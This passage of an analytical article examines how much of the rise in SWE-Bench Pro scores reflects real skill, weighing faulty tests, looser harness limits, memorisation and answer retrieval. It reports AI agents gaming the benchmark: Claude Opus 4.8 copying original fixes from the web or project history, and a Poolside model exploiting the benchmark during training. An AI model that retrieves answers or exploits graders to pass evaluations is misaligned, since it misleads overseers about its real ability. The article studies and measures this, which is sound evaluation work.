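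The added lists of requirements raise scores substantially. GPT-5 passed 25.9% of the public tasks when given these lists and the names of the required functions, but only 8.4% when given just the problem description. Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 22.7% to 8.2%. Deng and colleagues attribute the fall to tests that reject valid alternatives, but some of it may occur because a detailed list of requirements also makes the work easier. A correct patch can still fail if the list omits a single requirement.

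### The models behind the two scores

OpenAI doesn't name the models that scored 23.3% and 80.3%. The lower figure matches GPT-5's score at medium reasoning effort in Deng and colleagues' paper of September 2025. The higher one matches Claude Mythos 5's score, according to R&D World (2026), which took the figure from Anthropic's *System Card* of 9 June 2026. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Claude Fable 5's SWE-Bench Pro Score Is Contested* credits 80.3% to Claude Fable 5, but R&D World gives that model 80.0%.

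For the lower score, Deng and colleagues used the SWE-Agent harness and stopped the model after 50 turns (a turn is issuing one command and reading the result) or once it had spent $2 on a task. In October 2025, Scale AI acknowledged that these limits held models back and began new runs with 250 turns and no cost limit. Claude Sonnet 4's score rose from 17.6% to 42.7% with no change in the model.

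Anthropic tested Mythos 5 under much more favorable conditions. Tech Jacks Solutions notes that Anthropic used its own harness, and Digital Applied (2026) adds that Anthropic ran its models at maximum effort and averaged their scores over five trials.

The table shows the main steps between the two scores. The later figures are Anthropic's own, as reported by R&D World, CAIS and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding*.

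| Model | Tester and limits | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, medium effort | Scale AI, 50 turns and $2 | 23.3% |
| GPT-5, high effort | Scale AI, 50 turns and $2 | 25.9% |
| GPT-5, high effort | Scale AI, 250 turns | 41.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 53.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 77.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 64.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 69.2% |
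| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 80.3% |

GPT-5's score rose 18.5 points, about a third of the 57-point rise, with 2.6 points coming from higher reasoning effort and 15.9 from looser limits. The 15.9 is uncertain because GPT-5 scored only 36.3% in Scale AI's first run with 250 turns. Even so, 23.3% is clearly too low a starting point for a comparison with Mythos 5.

The benchmark also changed between the two scores. Deng and colleagues' notes in its code repository record that Scale AI removed some tests in February 2026. Some were outdated, such as those that required the year to be 2025, and others should never have been in the benchmark. A patch that failed only removed tests would now pass. The notes don't include the number of tasks affected, so nobody can tell from them how much the removals raised later scores.

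No organisation seems to have tested both GPT-5 and Mythos 5 under one harness. The closest substitute is Scale AI's own SWE-Bench Pro leaderboard, though it has no results for Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Its best early score without the tight limits was 43.6%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5. About a year later, by September 2026, the top score had risen 18 points to 61.5%, for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. Scale AI had also moved its leading entries from SWE-Agent to a simpler harness, mini-swe-agent, which it had found to give comparable results for Sonnet 4.5.

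CAIS used one harness throughout and blocked access to GitHub and to each project's later history. Its published comparison stops at Claude Opus 4.6, so it covers only 5 points of the rise. CAIS's results do show that GPT-5 is a poor baseline, because it scored 25% higher with OpenAI's Codex than with a plain command line, the largest such gap among the models compared.

### What OpenAI's auditors found

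OpenAI began its audit by running an automated filter over each task's instructions, tests and model attempts, which flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Agents built on Codex then investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher read their summaries and decided whether the task was broken. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, OpenAI had five experienced software engineers review each flagged task, and they found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's estimate of 30% lies between the two.

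The auditors sorted the faults into four main kinds: over-strict tests, requirements missing from the instructions, misleading instructions, and low-coverage tests. The Decoder describes a task from Open Library, an online catalogue of books, in which the instructions specify one space but the hidden test requires two, so a model that follows the instructions will fail.

Of these faults, only low-coverage tests mainly help models. The engineers chose low coverage as the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents and researcher. The engineers were also more likely to find several faults in one task, so they may have noticed weak tests in tasks that the agents had already classified as over-strict.

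Even 9.4% may be too low. After Scale AI discarded 33 tasks for insufficient tests and released a repaired edition, *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) still found deliberately wrong patches that passed on 23 of 100 sampled tasks. The count of 23 shows how many tasks have tests that a wrong patch can pass, not how often models' ordinary patches are wrong.

Datacurve, which makes a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, also audited SWE-Bench Pro. It reported 8.5% false acceptances and 24.0% false rejections, according to The Machine Herald (2026), a news site whose article credits a language model as its author. This account is second-hand, and Datacurve gains if developers think poorly of SWE-Bench Pro, but the 24.0% is close to OpenAI's results. If we leave out the low-coverage tasks, the agents and researcher found faults that mostly cause false rejections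 in 23.3% of tasks, and the engineers found them in 24.7%.

### Scale AI's repaired edition

Scale AI's closest thing to a reply is SWE-Bench Pro V2, which Dan and colleagues released with Reflection AI in October 2026. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the repairs. When they changed an instruction in response to a confirmed flag, a second engineer who hadn't seen the original task or its solution had to solve the new version from the text alone.

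They repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, so their changes affected 66% of the benchmark, more than twice OpenAI's estimate of the faulty share. The two figures measure different things:

| Main reason for the change | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something unstated | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Instructions give away the solution or tests | 18 | 4 |
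| Insufficient tests | 1 | 33 |
| Grading or environment problem | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

Most of the 228 repairs in the fifth row only changed files used in grading, for example so that the grader ran the relevant tests instead of all of a project's tests. Without these repairs and the miscellaneous changes, 231 tasks remain, or 32%. That is close to OpenAI's estimate, although the two lists may contain different tasks. Some of the grading problems could also have caused correct patches to fail, because running all the tests sometimes timed out or ran out of memory. The true share of faulty tasks could therefore be well above 32%.

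Dan and colleagues also found that the faults were still lowering strong models' scores. In one task, a program lists the applications on a Mac, and the hidden test expects the name "Sample" for an application whose folder is called "Sample.app". The original instructions didn't mention removing ".app". No model passed until the engineers added this detail, and then all five did.

The study gives results for 27 tasks with repaired instructions. Every system had failed 18 of them under the old wording, but all the frontier systems now solve 15. If strong models had remembered or looked up everything the hidden tests required, they would have passed these tasks before the repair.

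### Applying the bound

The smallest gain on sound tasks consistent with the total scores is the rise minus the faulty share, divided by the sound share. This minimum depends heavily on which earlier score we choose.

| Comparison | Rise | Minimum gain if 27.4% are faulty | If 30% | If 34.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with tight limits to Mythos 5 | 57.0 points | 41 points | 39 points | 35 points |
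| GPT-5 with 250 turns to Mythos 5 | 38.5 points | 15 points | 12 points | 7 points |
| Opus 4.5 to Mythos 5, both tested by Anthropic | 28.7 points | 2 points | No proven gain | No proven gain |

The first row proves a large rise in the pass rate on sound tasks, but part of that rise comes from the looser limits, which help on sound tasks as well as faulty ones. The second row removes most of this effect and still proves a gain at all three estimates. One developer produced both scores in the third row, so the set-ups are probably more alike, but the rise is too small to prove much from totals alone.

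These minimums assume that GPT-5 failed every faulty task and Mythos 5 passed every one, which is very unlikely. GPT-5 probably passed some of the tasks with weak tests. Strong models also kept failing some tasks until Scale AI repaired the instructions, which suggests that Mythos 5 failed some faulty ones.

Less extreme assumptions give very different results. Suppose that 30% of the tasks are faulty, and that GPT-5 with 250 turns passed 10% of them while Mythos 5 passed 50%. The faulty tasks would then account for 12 of the 38.5 points, and the pass rate on the sound tasks would rise by 38 points, so the faults would have almost no effect on the size of the rise. If Mythos 5 instead passed 80% of the faulty tasks, they would account for 21 points, and the gain on the sound tasks would be 25 points.

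Faulty tasks exaggerate a rise only if their pass rate grows by more than the overall score does, which in this comparison means by more than 38.5 points. Nobody has published the results needed to check whether it did.

The bound would disappear if the percentage of faulty tasks equaled the rise in points. For the full 57-point rise, that threshold is 57%, which is below the 66% of tasks that Dan and colleagues changed or removed. For the 38.5-point rise, it is 38.5%, not far above the engineers' figure. The conclusion that models improved on sound tasks therefore depends a good deal on how many of the grading problems in V2's predecessor affected marks.

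### Passes on tasks that should reject correct work

If 30% of the tasks are faulty, the sound tasks can contribute at most 70 points to a model's score, so at least 10 of Mythos 5's 80 points must have come from faulty tasks. That minimum is about 8 points using the agents' count of faulty tasks and 14 using the engineers' count.

Correct and incomplete work can both pass a low-coverage test, so this isn't proof of cheating. If Mythos 5 passed all the low-coverage tasks, they would account for about 4 points by the agents' count or 9 by the engineers'. The other 4 or 5 points, roughly 26 to 36 tasks, would still come from tasks with over-strict tests, missing requirements or misleading instructions.

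Correct work may sometimes pass those tasks too, by luck or because it follows the project's conventions. A perfect solver would have to pass between 15% and 20% of those faulty tasks to score 80.3%, which seems quite possible. Mythos 5 presumably failed some sound tasks, so it must have passed a larger share of the faulty ones.

Datacurve's figures lead to the same puzzle. If its 24.0% means that graders reject that share of correct solutions, a perfect solver would average 76%, which is below Mythos 5's score. Either Mythos 5 was better than most solvers at producing what the tests required, or the graders' error rate was lower for its work than for the work Datacurve examined. Memory, answer retrieval and good guesses about a project's conventions could all have this effect.

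### Looking up the fix

Answer retrieval can raise the pass rate on sound and faulty tasks alike, so the bound doesn't rule it out. The clearest evidence that it matters comes from Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes how Cursor had a model audit all 731 of Claude Opus 4.8's runs on SWE-Bench Pro. Cursor gave the model the task and a record of everything the agent did, but not whether the patch had passed.

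In 57% of the runs, Opus 4.8 found the original fix on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it searched the project's stored history for the later change that fixed the bug. Overall, the auditor classified 63% of the successful runs as retrieving the fix.

Cursor then removed the stored history and blocked network access, except to sites that host software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

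With access closed, Opus 4.8 still solved at least about half of the tasks for which it had previously retrieved the fix. Out of every 100 tasks, it passed about 87 with open access, retrieving the fix for 55 and solving the other 32 without it. With access closed, it passed 73, a fall of 14 points. If it solved all 32 again and none of the 13 it had failed, the remaining 41 passes came from the 55 tasks for which it had retrieved the fix. Even if it also solved all 13, which is unlikely, it must have passed 28 of the 55.

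The most natural explanation is that looking up a fix is often quicker than working it out, so a model may do it even for problems it could have solved itself. The 63% describes how Opus 4.8 got its passes, and the 14 points measure how much its score depended on access. Dan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they blocked GitHub for another leading model, which still passed about two thirds of the tasks it had previously passed by copying. It lost 114 tasks, equal to 16 points on the full benchmark.

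Some of the remaining passes may not be independent work. The model may have memorized fixes during training, and the permitted package sites might carry later releases of some projects that include the fix. Conversely, the auditing model may have counted some runs as retrieval when the agent looked at the original fix but would have written the same code without it.

Closing access lowers scores by different amounts on different tests. Dan and colleagues cite another repaired edition, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, whose makers found that 186 of one model's passes became failures and only 15 failures became passes. That would be a net loss of 23 percentage points on 731 tasks. Jain notes that the size of the gap depends on the prompt, and that models tried to retrieve answers more often when Cursor told them to work without stopping.

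### A loophole that newer models began to use

According to CAIS, the loophole already existed in the original SWE-Agent set-up, which also exposed each project's full history. The models that Deng and colleagues tested in 2025 could therefore have searched it, but later models seem to have done so more often. Closing access lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score on SWE-Bench Pro by less than 1 point, compared with 14.1 points for Opus 4.8. In Cursor's standard set-up, retrieval therefore added at least 13 points to the rise between these two models.

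Jain gives fuller results for SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark of fixes from public codebases in several programming languages:

| Model at maximum effort | Access open | Access closed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% |

The score rises by almost 15 points from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 with access open, but by only 6 with access closed, so about 60% of the apparent improvement was due to retrieval. The GPT models in the study generally had smaller gaps between the two scores and did not show the same increase, so this doesn't happen to every model as it gets stronger.

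Cursor has its own models and private benchmark to promote, but its model fared worst in the comparison, which makes the result more credible.

Training can produce a jump like this within days. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by the AI company Poolside, reports that a training run raised the SWE-Bench Pro score of the company's Laguna M.1 model by 20% over a weekend, to about 64%. The model had not improved in the same way on other benchmarks, and Poolside's engineers traced the jump to an exploit, which they fixed.

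Subtracting Cursor's 14 points directly from Anthropic's scores would be a mistake, however. Anthropic reported 69.2% for Opus 4.8, which is below the 73.0% that Cursor measured with access closed. This suggests that retrieval inflated Anthropic's figure much less than Cursor's, although the two harnesses may have differed in other ways. Even with 14 points removed, Mythos 5's score would be 66%, 24 points above GPT-5's score with 250 turns. Removing Composer's larger gap of 21 points would leave a rise of 18 points.

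### Artificial Analysis drops the benchmark

In mid-June 2026, a few weeks before OpenAI published its audit, Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its Coding Agent Index because of copied fixes. According to Epoch AI, agents running DeepSWE have no internet access, and all current entries use the same harness.

The Decoder reports that with the change, GPT-5.5 in Codex rose from 65 to 76 points on the index and overtook Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, which had 73. GPT-5.5 had scored 31 on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on the index's other tests.

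This fits Cursor's finding that Claude models retrieved more answers than GPT models. But retrieval is probably not the whole explanation, because OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) gives GPT-5.5 a score of 58.6% on SWE-Bench Pro, almost twice Artificial Analysis's score. Some difference in set-up must have lowered the model's score a lot in Artificial Analysis's test.

OpenAI's own table has a similar reversal. Claude Opus 4.7 leads GPT-5.5 by 5.7 points on SWE-Bench Pro but trails it by 13.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The benchmarks test different kinds of work, so the reversal could reflect real differences in ability. Still, even before the audit, a lead on SWE-Bench Pro was weak evidence of a general lead in coding.

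### Signs of memorisation

The copyleft licences evidently did not keep the benchmark out of training data. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it put an asterisk beside the SWE-Bench Pro scores, with a note that "labs have noted evidence of memorization". Ganhotra quotes this note and a footnote for Opus 4.7 in which Anthropic acknowledges that its memorisation checks flagged some of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual.

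Neither note gives the number of points involved. OpenAI's note is also a general warning about the benchmark, attached to a row in which a competitor's model scored highest.

In Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, removing tasks with signs of memorisation shrank the model's lead over Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. A reduction of that size would make little difference to the 24.4-point lead Anthropic reports on SWE-Bench Pro, although such checks can miss a single remembered name or message.

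Scale AI's private tasks are a better test because their solutions are not on the public web, so models can't look them up and are unlikely to have seen them in training. In 2025, the best score on these tasks was 17.8%, for Claude Opus 4.1. By September 2026, Muse Spark 1.1 led Scale AI's private SWE-Bench Pro leaderboard with 51.5%, a rise of 34 points. On Scale AI's public leaderboard, the best score rose by 38 points over the same period, from 23.3% to 61.5%.

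If memory or retrieval had caused most of the public rise, we would expect a much smaller rise on the private tasks. The 4-point difference is within the margin of error, since there are only 276 private tasks.

The looser limits probably contributed to both rises. Deng and colleagues' early private scores seem to come from runs limited to 50 turns, and lifting that limit on the public tasks raised GPT-5's score by 16 points and Sonnet 4's by 25. If the effect on the private tasks were similar, the real improvement by this measure would be between 9 and 18 points. The private tasks may also have faulty tests, because Scale AI made them in the same way. Muse Spark 1.1 is also a different model from Mythos 5, so the comparison provides little evidence about the last 19 points of the public rise, from 61.5% to 80.3%.

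### The results that are still missing

V2 shows that recent models can do nearly all of this work without looking up the answers. Dan and colleagues cut off the network, removed the fixes from the projects' histories and graded each patch in a fresh copy of the environment. Claude Opus 5 passed 99.4% of the 642 tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 95.5%. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that these precautions don't prevent models from using fixes they remember from training.

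The engineers changed only the shared grading software in 251 of the 642 tasks. Opus 5 failed only four tasks in total, so it passed at least 247 of these, or 98%. GPT-5 passed about 170 public tasks when it scored 23.3%. If all 170 were among the 251, its pass rate on them would be 68%, which is the highest it could have been. The pass rate on these tasks therefore rose by at least 30 points, and retrieval cannot account for the later result.

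This calculation doesn't work with GPT-5's score at 250 turns. With that limit, GPT-5 passed about 305 tasks, more than the 251 in question, so we can't rule out from the totals alone that it had already passed all of them. That is hardly plausible, but only its task-by-task results can show how many of the 251 it passed. Deng and colleagues committed to publishing evaluation results for the public set, so this check may not require rerunning anything.

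For anyone to calculate how much of the rise from 41.8% to 80.3% came from sound tasks, Anthropic would have to publish which tasks Mythos 5 passed at the later end of the rise, and whether the model could access the internet or the projects' histories. OpenAI would also have to publish the labels for its 200 and 249 broken tasks.

A simpler option would be to run GPT-5 on V2 with the same closed network and a 250-turn limit. The comparison with recent models would then avoid most of the faulty tasks, the retrieval and the difference in limits. Memory of the original fixes could still explain some of the gain, and only a comparison on private or newly written tasks could separate memory from improved skill.
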